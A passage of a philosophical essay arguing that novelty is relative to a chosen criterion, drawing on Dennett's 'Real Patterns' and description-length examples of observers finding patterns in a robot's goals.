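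The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar view of patterns in "Real Patterns" (1991). He held that data contain a real pattern if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail. Different observers may use different patterns in the same data, accept different numbers of errors, and all make successful predictions.

Suppose the robot sets 100 goals, each about either stacking or noise. Listing them takes 100 bits. Anna has a rule that is right about all but 10 of them. Stating the rule and the number of exceptions takes 20 bits, and identifying the exceptions takes another 44, for a total of 64. Ben has a simpler rule that takes 10 bits but leaves 15 exceptions, which take 58 bits to identify, for a total of 68. Both totals are under 100, so both have found a real pattern, although they disagree about which goals are exceptions. Carl's rule also takes 10 bits but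 leaves 45 exceptions, which bring his total to 106. That is longer than the list, so on this measure Carl has not found a pattern, even if he believes he has.

If the next goal breaks Anna's rule but fits Ben's, it is unexpected for Anna and expected for Ben. Both statements can be true because each specifies the rule it depends on, and anyone with the rules and the record can check them. Similarly, the robot's stack of four was new by the robot's success states but not by its ranking of policies. But if two people get different answers by the same criterion, at least one of them is wrong.

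Verdicts are harder to check when nobody can state the criterion. If a visitor says that the loud drop feels new, other people can ask again later or test whether the visitor's verdicts are consistent and predictable. They can learn how the visitor judges, but they can't work out the correct answer for a new case as they could with a formula.

A defender of absolute novelty would have to show that one criterion of sameness is correct for every observer, whatever that observer wants to explain. Even if the criterion excluded "stoisy" goals and prime numbers, it would still have to determine whether a fourth block makes a new goal. The defender would have to justify giving the tower's balance more or less weight than the length of the robot's arm, and would also need a comparison set that did not depend on anyone's memory or on where someone had drawn the system's boundary.

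The criterion would also have to remain usable after a change of metamodel, so its vocabulary would need to cover kinds of goal that nobody has thought of yet. Solomonoff's ideal predictor comes closest, but it depends on the choice of programming language and nobody can build it. Even if someone found a criterion without these faults, the defender would still have to explain why an engineer who wants to know whether the robot needs a longer arm should use that criterion to count the robot's goals.
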